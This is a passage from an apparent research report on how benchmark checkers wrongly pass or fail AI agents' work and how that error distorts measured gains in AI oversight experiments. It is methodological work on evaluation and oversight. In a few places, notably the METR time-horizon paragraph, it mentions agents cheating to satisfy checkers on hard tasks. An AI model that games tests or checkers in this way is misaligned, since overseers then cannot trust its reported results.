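Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In django-10973, the agent must change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert it to text. The issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, does not mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the new test overspecified. Rejections like this inflate the 20% figure, although mistakes that the new tests also miss lower it.

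These percentages are all shares of passes, whereas the false-pass rate α is a share of wrong attempts. The 30 submissions made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed. If all of these and the 2,184 rejections were wrong, the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, so α was 36%. The same calculation on Wang and colleagues' estimate gives 97 of 720, or 13%. Some of the failed attempts were probably correct, and leaving them out would raise both figures.

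Checks written by hand for a benchmark have gaps too. The checks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, are designed to accept any implementation that provides the requested functions, and *Veritas* rates them the strongest official checks it examined. *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch for each of 106 tasks. On 36 tasks, at least one of the incomplete patches still got full marks.

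This count assumes that every removed block was necessary. On Terminal-Bench, the same researchers damaged correct solutions, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. The researchers examined these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement and 10 were wrong. The patches in the DeepSWE audit were also constructed, so the finding does not measure how often agents make mistakes that the checks miss.

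On τ²-bench, the researchers created near-miss solutions by removing one required action or changing one value to a neighbouring one. On 33 of 146 tasks, the checker rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted at least one near-miss. On those 33 tasks, it caught 53% of the near-misses on average.

### Whether false passes rise with difficulty

There is much less evidence on whether difficulty affects wrong passes than on whether it affects false fails. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *UTBoost* nor *SWE-ABS* breaks down wrong passes by estimated repair time, patch size or how often agents solve the task. All three studies start from patches that passed, so they exclude tasks where no agent's patch had passed. This limited *UTBoost* to 82% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's annotations and the *SWE-ABS* tests are public, so a researcher could match them task by task and compare wrong passes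 across the bands of estimated repair time.

*SWE-ABS* compares the effect of strengthening tests on SWE-bench Verified and on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents succeed much less often. The new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests on 65% of the Pro tasks and 50% of the Verified tasks. Average scores fell by 16.5 percentage points on Pro and 14.6 on Verified. The researchers call these effects comparable and conclude that task difficulty and test strength are "orthogonal", or unrelated.

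The new tests exposed gaps on a larger share of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-Bench Pro had only 13 submissions and so fewer patches per task that could expose a gap. Among SWE-Bench Pro's Python tasks, the share was 75%. This might mean that harder tasks have weaker tests, but the figures don't establish that, because the two benchmarks also use different projects. Within SWE-bench Verified alone, the share ranges from 28% for scikit-learn to 82% for astropy among projects with at least ten tasks. The safest conclusion is that a harder benchmark can have weak tests too.

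One reason to expect a rise is that longer tasks leave more behaviour unchecked. A change of fifty lines affects more cases than a change of five, and developers may test only the main ones. Whether this raises α depends on how many mistakes the agent makes. Suppose the tests check each required behaviour with probability c, independently of the others, and a wrong attempt gets e behaviours wrong. It passes only if the tests miss all of them:

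α = (1 − c)^e

If c is 0.8, an attempt with one mistake passes 20% of the time and an attempt with two passes 4% of the time. If c falls to 0.6, those rates rise to 40% and 16%. So α rises with task length if the tests cover a smaller share of longer tasks, but falls if agents make more mistakes per attempt on them.

Counting the tasks with at least one gap does not show whether α is higher for long tasks. If c is 0.8, there is a 36% chance that at least one behaviour goes unchecked in a task that requires two, and an 89% chance in a task that requires ten. An audit like the one of DeepSWE would therefore tend to find flaws in a larger share of long tasks even if α were the same for all tasks.

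*SWE-ABS* also has results that suggest α could fall on hard tasks. The researchers ran the stronger tests on patches from models that worked only through a command line. The last column below is calculated from their scores, counting every rejected patch and every original failure as a wrong attempt.

| Model | Original pass rate | Passes the new tests reject | Wrong attempts that passed originally |
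|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-5 nano | 35% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 30% | 3% |

All five models were checked with the same tests, but the strongest model's wrong attempts passed about fifteen times as often as the weakest model's. A weak model probably makes more obvious mistakes, which even poor tests catch. A strong model might also make obvious mistakes on tasks far beyond its ability, which would lower α_d in the hardest band. This is a guess, because the table compares models, not difficulty bands.

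Cheating is a second reason to expect more false passes on hard tasks. An agent that cannot solve a task honestly may find another way to satisfy the checker.

METR's June 2026 time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The simplest explanation for the gap is that much of the cheating happened on long tasks, because the horizon depends on where the success rate falls to one half. However, METR does not consider the figures robust, and they don't measure how often wrong solutions passed at each level of difficulty.

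### Why a pass means less on a hard task

Even if α is the same in every band, a larger share of the passes on hard tasks will be wrong. Agents make more wrong attempts on those tasks, so more of them can slip through, and there are fewer correct attempts to outnumber them. If a fraction s of attempts is correct, the share of passes that are wrong is

α(1 − s) / [α(1 − s) + (1 − β)s]

Suppose the checker passes 10% of wrong attempts and never fails a correct one. For every 100 attempts:

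| Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Wrong attempts that pass | All passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 91 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 9% |
| 20 | 80 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| 5 | 95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 66% |

On the easiest tasks, the checker passes 91% of solutions when 90% are correct. On the hardest, it passes 14.5% when 5% are correct, so about two in three of the solutions it passes are wrong.

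The increase would be smaller if α fell as tasks got harder. Across the five models above, the pass rate fell from 74% to 8%, but the share of passes that were rejected stayed between 22% and 34% because the weaker models' wrong attempts passed less often.

False fails further increase the share of wrong passes by removing correct attempts from the passes. If 20 of 100 attempts are correct and the false-fail rate is 41%, roughly the rate for SWE-bench Verified tasks over an hour, about 12 correct attempts pass alongside the 8 wrong ones, so about 40% of the passes are wrong. The overall pass rate is still almost exactly 20%, the true success rate, because the 8 false passes offset the roughly 8 false fails.

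## Tool-use and computer-use benchmarks: valid but unusual solutions marked as failures

When an agent books a flight, edits a spreadsheet or searches the web, there is usually no code for unit tests to run. Instead, the checker compares the agent's result with the one the task's author expected, as in τ-bench. Depending on the benchmark, the result may be the final state of a database or computer, the address or text of a web page, or a written answer.

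### How a correct result fails to match

These checkers mostly test the final result, so an unusual sequence of clicks doesn't cause a failure by itself. Errors occur when the agent reaches an acceptable result that the checker's author did not foresee. For example, an agent asked to make a document's headings bold can format each heading by hand or change the heading style once, and the printed pages will look the same. A checker that searches the file for bold formatting applied directly to each heading will reject the style change.

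Checkers also reject correct written answers because of their form. PHYBench, a set of physics questions, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top, each of weight P. The reference answer is √6·P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the equivalent answer P/(3√6) and scored zero. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this case from a project in which physicists regraded six sets of physics questions. These are single questions rather than agent tasks, but checkers for agents can also reject valid forms. In the *Veritas* audit, Zhang and colleagues found that one evaluation program in Agents' Last Exam gives zero for the standard syntax of SLURM, a job scheduler for computing clusters.

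### An audit of 150 failed episodes

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 150 episodes that five benchmarks had recorded as failures were really failures. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judged every episode from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the episodes without seeing each other's labels or the models'. These were all 74 episodes on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. When the two human groups agreed, their label was final, and when they differed, a majority vote decided. The researchers kept the models' agreed label for the other 46 episodes.

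| Benchmark | What the checker compares | Failed episodes | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | Answer, page address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
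| WorkArena (office workflows) | Records and fields in the ServiceNow platform | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (the live web) | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Overall, 23 of the 150 fail verdicts were wrong, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 episodes (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In one of these, a WebArena agent was asked which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book, and it correctly listed all five.

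In the other 7 episodes (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task asks for the computer's battery level, but the benchmark's virtual machine has no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another.

Broken tasks do not count as false fails here. An agent stopped by a CAPTCHA has not found a restaurant, so "fail" correctly describes the outcome, though it misrepresents the agent's ability. An overseer who judges that episode a failure will agree with the checker. WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts but pose different problems for an oversight experiment, because all of WebArena's wrong verdicts rejected correct work and none of AssistantBench's did.

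The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks with confidence. Intervals calculated by the same method put the true rate between 0% and 14% for WorkArena (0 out of 24) and between 10% and 42% for WebArena (5 out of 23). The measured rate also depends on who judges. Among the 104 episodes that everyone judged, Claude found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each found 13.5% wrong, and the other human group found 20.2% wrong. Dong and colleagues deliberately included every episode on which the models disagreed, so judges would probably differ less on an ordinary sample.

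With screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 14 cases of rejected correct work and Claude identified 10. Without them, GPT-5.5 identified 8 and Claude 6. An oversight method that shows the overseer more of what happened may therefore lead it to contradict the checker more often when the checker is wrong.

### Checkers that use a language model

One remedy for literal matching is to have a language model compare the answers. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses a model to mark each answer against a list of factual claims. Zhang and colleagues tested this judge on 500 tasks, using answers they constructed from the reference claims. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks (9%).

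The new wording may explain only part of that. When the researchers submitted the reference claims word for word, the judge still did not credit every claim on 25 tasks. When they submitted identical input twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40.

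For Agents' Last Exam, an AI auditor checked the evaluation programs of 82 tasks for defects, and a second AI tried to refute its findings. The researchers then ran counterexamples for some of the surviving findings and confirmed that 27 of the 82 programs accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived refutation, 91 would make a program too lenient and 29 too strict. False passes may therefore be a bigger problem than false fails on this benchmark.

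The same audit found no false fails on τ²-bench, whose checker mainly compares databases. The researchers submitted correct solutions that differed from the reference on each of 146 tasks, but they made these solutions by adding something harmless to the reference, such as an extra lookup, which doesn't change the database. The result therefore doesn't show how the checker handles a customer's request that has a second acceptable outcome, which is where comparing databases is most likely to reject a correct solution.

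Zhang and colleagues also had AI agents write new checkers without access to the reference solutions. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, the checkers from their own system rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In some cases, the agent writing the checker guessed an exact answer, and the checker rejected everything else. A researcher who replaces a benchmark's lenient checker with a generated one may therefore get fewer false passes but more false fails.

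All of these results come from constructed answers, so they do not show how often real agents submit work that sets off the error.

### From wrong fail verdicts to a false-fail rate

Dong and colleagues' 10.7% is a share of fail verdicts, whereas the false-fail rate β is a share of correct attempts. β can be much higher or lower than 10.7%, depending on how often the agent passes.

Let p be the share of attempts that the checker passes, f the share of fail verdicts that reject correct work, and g the share of passes that are wrong. Out of all attempts, f(1 − p) are correct but failed, and (1 − g)p are correct and passed. So

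β = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − g)p]

If every pass is right, g is zero. With f at 10.7%, 100 attempts then give the following results:

| Passes | Fails | Correct attempts among the fails | False-fail rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 40 | 60 | 6.4 | 14% |
| 20 | 80 | 8.6 | 30% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.6 | 49% |

If an agent passes 10 of 100 attempts, and only slightly more of its correct attempts pass than fail, the checker has rejected nearly half of its correct work. If half of those 10 passes were wrong, β, the share of correct attempts that the checker rejects, would rise to 66%.

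The same arithmetic affects any comparison between easy and hard tasks. Suppose β is 14% on both, and the checker never passes wrong work. If the agent passes 40% of its attempts on the easy tasks, 10.7% of the fail verdicts there will be wrong. If only one attempt in ten is correct on the hard tasks, just 1.5% will be wrong, because nearly all the failures are genuine. An audit of 150 failures on the hard tasks would find about two errors, and the checker would look far more reliable there than on the easy tasks. If auditors found the same share of wrong fail verdicts on both, β would have to be higher on the hard tasks, unless those tasks also had far fewer wrong passes for each correct pass.

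You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, provide data on a hard benchmark. Its 56 tasks come from physicists' own research projects, each of which took at least two weeks. The agent submits numerical results and a paper. It passes only if the results satisfy a test program and an AI reviewer finds that the work meets every essential requirement. Task authors and a team of physicists went through all 168 episodes of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, three for each task.

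The checker passed 25 episodes and failed 143. The physicists concluded that 9 of the 143 should have passed. Those 9 are only 6% of the failures but 26% of the 34 correct episodes. Correcting them raises the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. You et al. also repaired the flawed tasks and reran or regraded the affected episodes, which gave a similar pass rate of 19.6%.

Few of the errors they describe involve unusual physics. In one case, text-recognition software dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy. In another, the task required such a large grid of values that correct code hit a run-time error. In a third, the agent lost marks over a convention the task left ambiguous. The errors also cluster by task. For example, the reviewers judged that all three attempts at a task on optical tweezers had been wrongly failed. Nine errors on a handful of tasks give only a rough estimate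 of β, and the estimate assumes that all 25 original passes were right.

The number of passes also depended on the AI reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard reviewer, passed 37 of 166 episodes by Claude Opus 5.5. When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the same episodes, it passed 44.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, shows the opposite pattern. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, manual scoring corrected "a few grading errors" in the results of Claude Opus 4.5, and the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. The only source for the size of the correction is a weaker one, the online magazine Aigazine, which reports that the score rose from 78% to 95%. If those figures are right and cover the same tasks, about 77% of the fail verdicts were wrong (17 of 22 percentage points), but β would be 18% (17/95), lower than on FrontierPhysics.

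| Benchmark | Pass rate before correction | Share of fail verdicts that were wrong | False-fail rate β, if all passes were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics (GPT-6 Astra) | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (Claude Opus 4.5) | 78% | 77% | 18% |

Judged by its fail verdicts, CORE-Bench has much the worse checker. Yet a correct attempt was somewhat more likely to fail on FrontierPhysics.

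### Unusual solutions are not the same as hard tasks

There is good evidence that these checkers reject valid results their designers did not foresee. It is largely unknown whether they do so more often on hard tasks, because Dong et al., Zhang et al., and You et al. do not break down the errors by difficulty.

A task's exposure to this kind of error depends on how many acceptable results it has, or how many ways there are to write them down, rather than on how hard it is. Picking five book recommendations is not hard, but an agent can present the list in many ways. Filling in a long form correctly may be much harder and still leave only one right set of records, which could be why the audit found no errors on WorkArena.

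Longer tasks may leave more room for a mismatch, as larger code changes do, but the computer-use audit covers few of them. Episodes on OSWorld take roughly 30 actions. Dong and colleagues did not include its successor, OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

Studying only failures adds to the confusion. On three of their question sets, Ansari and colleagues audited questions on which the checker had marked every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts wrong. They attributed 148 of the 152 audited cases to flawed questions, flawed reference answers or grading errors. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, theirs looked where errors were most likely. PRISM-Physics, one of the three sets, shows how much such errors can distort apparent difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 13% on it. After the physicists removed 26 of the 100 questions and replaced the rule-based grading,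 the model scored 95% on the rest.

An audit that samples passes as well as failures avoids part of this problem. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit, in which human reviewers of 120 web-agent episodes found the scripted checks right about 89% of the time. But a single accuracy figure does not separate false fails from false passes, or easy tasks from hard ones.

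FrontierPhysics consists of hard tasks and has a high false-fail rate, about 26%. But it has no easy tasks for comparison, and a lost minus sign could just as easily have caused a false fail on a homework exercise. The computer-use benchmarks cannot serve as the easy tasks, because their checkers work differently and Dong and colleagues report no pass rates from which to calculate β. Tool-use and computer-use agents still lack a comparison across difficulty bands like the one for SWE-bench Verified.

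## How checker error changes a measured gain in overseer accuracy

In the judging design, an overseer gets credit for agreeing with the checker, whether both are right or both are wrong.

### One error rate in each band

Let a_d be the overseer's true accuracy in difficulty band d, and let e_d be the share of the band's episodes on which the checker is wrong, through either a false fail or a false pass. Suppose for now that the checker is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the overseer is. Then both are right on a share (1 − e_d)a_d of the episodes and both are wrong on a share e_d(1 − a_d). A verdict can only be pass or fail, so two wrong verdicts always match. Measured accuracy is the sum of the two shares:

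(1 − e_d)a_d + e_d(1 − a_d) = e_d + (1 − 2e_d)a_d

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy, e = 0.02 | Measured accuracy, e = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 52% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 56% |
| 100% | 98% | 60% |

Checker error pulls every score towards 50%, the score an overseer would get by tossing a coin. If the checker is wrong on 40% of episodes, a perfect overseer scores only 60%.

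To get the measured gain, subtract the accuracy without the oversight method from the accuracy with it. The checker's error rate is the same in both conditions, because the overseer judges the same episodes or others drawn from the same pool, so the first e_d cancels. If Δa_d is the true gain in band d, the measured gain there is (1 − 2e_d)Δa_d. Over the whole experiment,

true gain = Σ w_d Δa_d

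measured gain = Σ w_d (1 − 2e_d) Δa_d

If the error rate e is the same in every band, the measured gain is (1 − 2e) times the true gain. When e is below one half, checker error shrinks the measured gain but cannot change its sign. With an error rate of 10%, a true gain of 10 percentage points measures as 8. At one half the measured gain is zero, and above one half a true gain measures as a loss. Hardly anyone would use a checker that was wrong more than half the time overall, but its error rate could be that high on some tasks, such as those where agents usually succeed and the tests reject every correct patch.

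When the error rate differs between bands, it matters where the gain occurs. Write ē and Δā for the averages of e_d and Δa_d, weighted by the size of each band. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

measured gain = (1 − 2ē)Δā − 2Cov(e_d, Δa_d)

The first term is the gain that would be measured if the checker erred at its average rate in every band. The second term corrects for differences in the error rate between bands. When the method helps most in the bands where the checker is worst, the covariance is positive and the measured gain falls below the first term. Evidence suggests that checkers on coding benchmarks err most in the hard bands. Overseers also most need help on hard tasks, so an oversight method that works as intended will probably have a positive covariance.

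### Hidden, reversed and false gains

In an invented benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard episodes, the checker is wrong on 2% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so its average error rate ē is 0.21. The table shows the gains from three possible oversight methods in percentage points.

| | True gain, easy | True gain, hard | True gain, overall | (1 − 2ē)Δā | −2Cov | Measured gain |
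|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gain | 0 | +20 | +10 | +5.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 |
| Reversed gain | −8 | +20 | +6 | +3.5 | −5.3 | −1.8 |
| False gain | +8 | −20 | −6 | −3.5 | +5.3 | +1.8 |

In the hidden-gain example, suppose the overseer is right on 90% of easy episodes in both conditions, and on 60% of hard ones without the method and 80% with it. True accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, but measured accuracy rises only from 70.2% to 72.2%. With 500 separate episodes in each condition, the standard error of the measured gain is about 2.9 points, so the researcher could not distinguish a 2-point gain from chance. If the researcher scored the same experiment against true outcomes, the gain would be four standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 250 episodes per condition with true outcomes and about 8,000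 with the checker's verdicts.

Clinical trials lose power in the same way when software misclassifies their outcomes. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial of 2,512 patients in which a program reads medical records to find discussions about the goals of care. With perfect classification, the smallest difference the trial could detect was 5.4 points. This threshold grew faster than linearly as the program's error rates rose, but it stayed under 10 points even when the program correctly identified only 80% of the cases with a discussion and 80% of those without one. At those rates, the measured difference is 60% of the true one, compared with 20% in the hidden-gain example.

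Having the overseer judge the same 500 episodes in both conditions makes a gain easier to detect, but not by enough. Only *discordant episodes*, on which the overseer gives different verdicts with and without the method, can then contribute to the measured gain. Suppose the method only corrects 50 mistakes on hard episodes. The checker will agree with the new verdict on about 30 of them and with the old one on about 20. If the checker were equally likely to agree with either verdict, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five.

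In the reversed example, a point gained on easy tasks counts for 0.96 and a point gained on hard tasks for only 0.20. A one-point loss on easy tasks therefore cancels a 4.8-point gain on hard tasks in the measured result. If the method gains 20 points on hard tasks and loses between about 4.2 and 20 points on easy ones, a real overall gain will be measured as a loss.

A method could do this by giving overseers reasons to doubt easy judgements they would otherwise have got right. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing teams of AI agents with single agents on software and data tasks. Teams scored 15.7 points higher than single agents on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and 8.8 points higher on the next fifth. On the remaining three fifths, they scored 6.8 to 10.1 points lower. These are the checker's scores for the agents' work,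 not measurements of an overseer's accuracy. Sorting tasks by the single agent's score may also exaggerate the pattern, because some of its low scores were probably due to bad luck that a team would not repeat.

Checker error can also change which of two methods looks better. A method that gains 20 points on hard tasks and nothing on easy ones has a true gain of 10 and a measured gain of 2. A method that gains 10 points on easy tasks and nothing on hard ones has a true gain of 5 and a measured gain of 4.8. A researcher relying on the checker would choose the second.

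The 40% error rate is higher than the coding evidence supports. The earlier rough estimate of 41% for SWE-bench Verified tasks over an hour is a share of correct attempts only. The same errors make up 27% of all 1,350 attempts in that band, not counting an unknown number of false passes. For tasks under 15 minutes, the same calculation gives about 4%. With these two rates, the hidden gain would measure 4.6 points instead of 2, and the reversed gain would stay positive, at 0.9 points. It would reverse only if the loss on easy tasks exceeded 10 points. These rates could therefore easily hide half of a gain, but they would reverse one only if the method had large and opposite effects on easy and hard tasks.

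### Separate rates for false fails and false passes

A single error rate treats false fails and false passes alike, although a checker may make one far more often than the other. To separate them, let s_d be the share of attempts in the band that are correct, t_d the share of correct attempts that the overseer approves, and r_d the share of wrong attempts that it rejects. Assume that the overseer is equally likely to approve a correct attempt whether the checker passes or fails it, and equally likely to reject a wrong one. The earlier argument then applies to correct and wrong attempts separately:

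true gain = Σ w_d [s_d Δt_d + (1 − s_d) Δr_d]

measured gain = Σ w_d [s_d (1 − 2β_d) Δt_d + (1 − s_d)(1 − 2α_d) Δr_d]

If the method improves t_d and r_d by the same amount, this becomes the earlier formula, with e_d equal to s_dβ_d + (1 − s_d)α_d. But many methods will make an overseer more lenient or more strict, which improves one and worsens the other.

Suppose all tasks are equally difficult and half the attempts are correct. The checker fails 40% of correct attempts and passes 2% of wrong ones. With the method, the overseer's approval rate on correct attempts rises by 20 points, but its rejection rate on wrong ones falls by 8 points. The true gain is 6 points and the measured gain is −1.8, the same as in the reversed example. A checker can therefore reverse a gain even if its error rates don't vary with difficulty. Uniform error guarantees the right sign only if α also equals β. Otherwise,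 a checker with many false fails favours methods that make the overseer stricter, and one with many false passes favours methods that make it more lenient.

Overall accuracy can hide such a shift even when the reference verdicts are excellent. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI overseers on 2,464 criteria for investment-banking work. Two bankers judged every criterion independently, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria, so an overseer that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. The paper instead reports a score that depends on how many of the unmet criteria an overseer finds and how many of the criteria it flags are in fact unmet.

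### When the overseer repeats the checker's mistakes

So far the overseer's mistakes have been unrelated to the checker's. When they are related, the distortion can be much larger.

Suppose a checker passes 60 of 100 correct attempts at hard tasks and rejects the other 40. An unaided overseer approves 80% of each group. A second overseer has an aid that makes it look for the same details as the checker.

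| Overseer | Approves, of the 60 passed | Approves, of the 40 rejected | Agrees with the checker | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48 | 32 | 48 + 8 = 56% | 80% |
| Aided | 57 | 4 | 57 + 36 = 93% | 61% |

The aid appears to improve accuracy by 37 percentage points but reduces it by 19. If the aided overseer's mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, its measured accuracy would have been 52%, compared with a true accuracy of 61%.

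Let x_d be the share of episodes on which both are wrong, minus the share e_d(1 − a_d) expected by chance. The measured gain is then

measured gain = Σ w_d [(1 − 2e_d)Δa_d + 2Δx_d]

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each extra shared mistake creates two agreements. Suppose the overseer misjudges an episode that the checker gets right, and correctly judges one that the checker gets wrong. They disagree on both. If the overseer instead gets the first right and the second wrong, it makes the same number of mistakes but agrees with the checker on both. In the example, the first term of the formula contributes −3.8 points and the shared mistakes contribute +40.8 points.

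An aid could have this effect if it showed the overseer the developers' patch or tests. In the pylint task, for instance, an overseer who had read the tests might reject any patch without a function called `get_annotation`. An AI critic trained on checker verdicts could learn similar preferences, and a model that remembers the original fix might reject a patch because it looks different from that fix. Each of these would make the overseer agree with the checker more often, but not necessarily judge better whether a patch resolves the issue.

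Low-coverage tests can have the opposite effect and make a real improvement look like a loss. Suppose all 100 attempts are wrong, and the checker passes 20 of them because its tests miss their subtle mistakes. An unaided overseer misses the same 20 but catches 70 of the other 80. Its true accuracy is 70%, and it agrees with the checker on 90% of attempts. With an aid, it catches 15 of the 20 subtle mistakes and 72 of the other 80. True accuracy rises to 87%, but agreement falls to 77%. An overseer that noticed that the seaborn patch could pair the wrong values would lose credit, because the developers' test passed that patch.

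Mistakes can also coincide because some tasks are confusing. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides human labelling error into parts due to the item, the person and the circumstances. An ambiguous item can lead several careful people to the same wrong label. Similarly, a vague issue may mislead both the overseer and the person who wrote the tests.

If a difficulty band mixes clear and vague tasks, predicting the measured gain from the checker's average error rate will give the wrong answer. Suppose half the tasks in a band are clear and half are vague, and the checker is wrong on 10% of the clear tasks and 50% of the vague ones. A method raises the overseer's accuracy on the vague tasks from 60% to 80% and has no effect on the clear ones, so the true gain across the band is 10 points. Based on the average error rate of 30%, we would expect a measured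 gain of 4 points. The measured gain is actually zero, because the checker's verdicts on the vague tasks are no better than coin tosses.

### Judges who can see the checker's verdict

An audit by Kim and colleagues shows how strongly seeing a checker's verdict can influence a judge. Three AI models each judged the same 285 episodes twice. Both times they received the task's requirements, a summary of the agents' work and the report from the team's own AI reviewer. The first time they also saw whether the benchmark's checker, a fixed script, had passed the episode. The table shows the share of episodes each judge passed.

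| Judge | Checker's verdict shown | Checker's verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 14.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Checker, for comparison | 14.4% | 14.4% |

When the three judges could see the checker's verdict, each passed almost exactly as many episodes as the checker. Their agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It fell to 0.07 when the verdict was hidden. Kim and colleagues conclude that seeing the verdict had largely caused the earlier agreement, and that neither round independently validates the checker.

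These kappas measure how well the judges agree with one another, not with the checker. With the verdict hidden, Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini matched the checker on 82% and 83% of episodes. Both matched it less often than a judge that marked every episode as failed, which would have matched it on 86%.

Nobody established the true outcomes of the 285 episodes, so the audit cannot show how many wrong verdicts the judges copied. If the checker was always right, copying it made them more accurate. But an experiment that used the checker's verdict both as an oversight aid and to score the judges would very probably have found a large gain for Gemini, whether or not the checker was right. When the verdict was hidden, Gemini and the checker must have disagreed on at least 39% of episodes, because their pass rates differed by 39 percentage points.

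The same benchmark also provides verdicts from overseers that did not see the checker's result. In each team, one agent reads the requirements and makes a plan, a second does the work, and a third, the verifier, decides whether to approve the result. The verifier can read the requirements, the files and the second agent's logs, but cannot run code. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles, running each assignment three times on each of 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verifier's verdict and a checker's score.

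Verifiers approved 384 (49.4%) of the 778 submissions that the checker failed and rejected 20 of the 305 that it passed. Kim and colleagues call the approval rate for failed submissions the false-accept rate, and it ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. But an approval is false only if the checker was right to fail the submission.

They repeated the calculation on the 57 tasks that had passed an audit of the checker, and the rate fell to 38.7%. To pass, a task needed at least one solution that the checker had accepted, and models' pass rates on it had to differ by at least 10 points. The audit also included planting bugs in working solutions to see whether the checker caught them, but this was possible on only nine of the benchmark's 90 leaderboard tasks. No experts reviewed individual episodes.

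The drop from 49.4% to 38.7% may mean that some of the approvals in the full set were correct. Suppose the checker makes no errors on the audited tasks, and that on all tasks verifiers approve 38.7% of wrong submissions and 93% of correct ones, the rate found among submissions the checker passed. Then about 20% of the failed submissions in the full set would have to be correct to produce the 49.4% rate. Another plausible explanation is that the audit removed tasks that every model failed, and verifiers may find mistakes harder to see on those tasks.

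The audited rate may still include false fails, because a checker that accepts one correct solution can reject others. But only a very large number of false fails could explain the whole rate, so the verifiers probably approved a lot of wrong work. Kim and colleagues also report that counting the 942 runs without a verdict as rejections would lower the full-set rate to 22.3%, a bigger change than the audit made.

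The researchers examined the verifiers' verdicts because, in another experiment, removing the verifier had raised the team's average score by 5.5 points. They wanted to know whether errors by the verifier or by the checker caused the increase. Comparing the two sets of verdicts cannot settle that, because a disagreement does not show which is wrong.

### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have studied this kind of distortion for decades, because medical tests and questionnaires also misclassify people. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes two kinds of misclassification of a health outcome. Misclassification is *non-differential* if people exposed to a substance and unexposed people are equally likely to be misclassified, and *differential* if the probabilities differ.

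In an oversight experiment, the method corresponds to the treatment in a clinical trial, and the outcome is whether the overseer judged an episode correctly. The checker is an imperfect test for that outcome, and uniform checker error corresponds to non-differential misclassification. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* states that, in clinical trials, non-differential misclassification of a yes-or-no response biases the treatment effect towards zero, provided the misclassification is independent of other errors.

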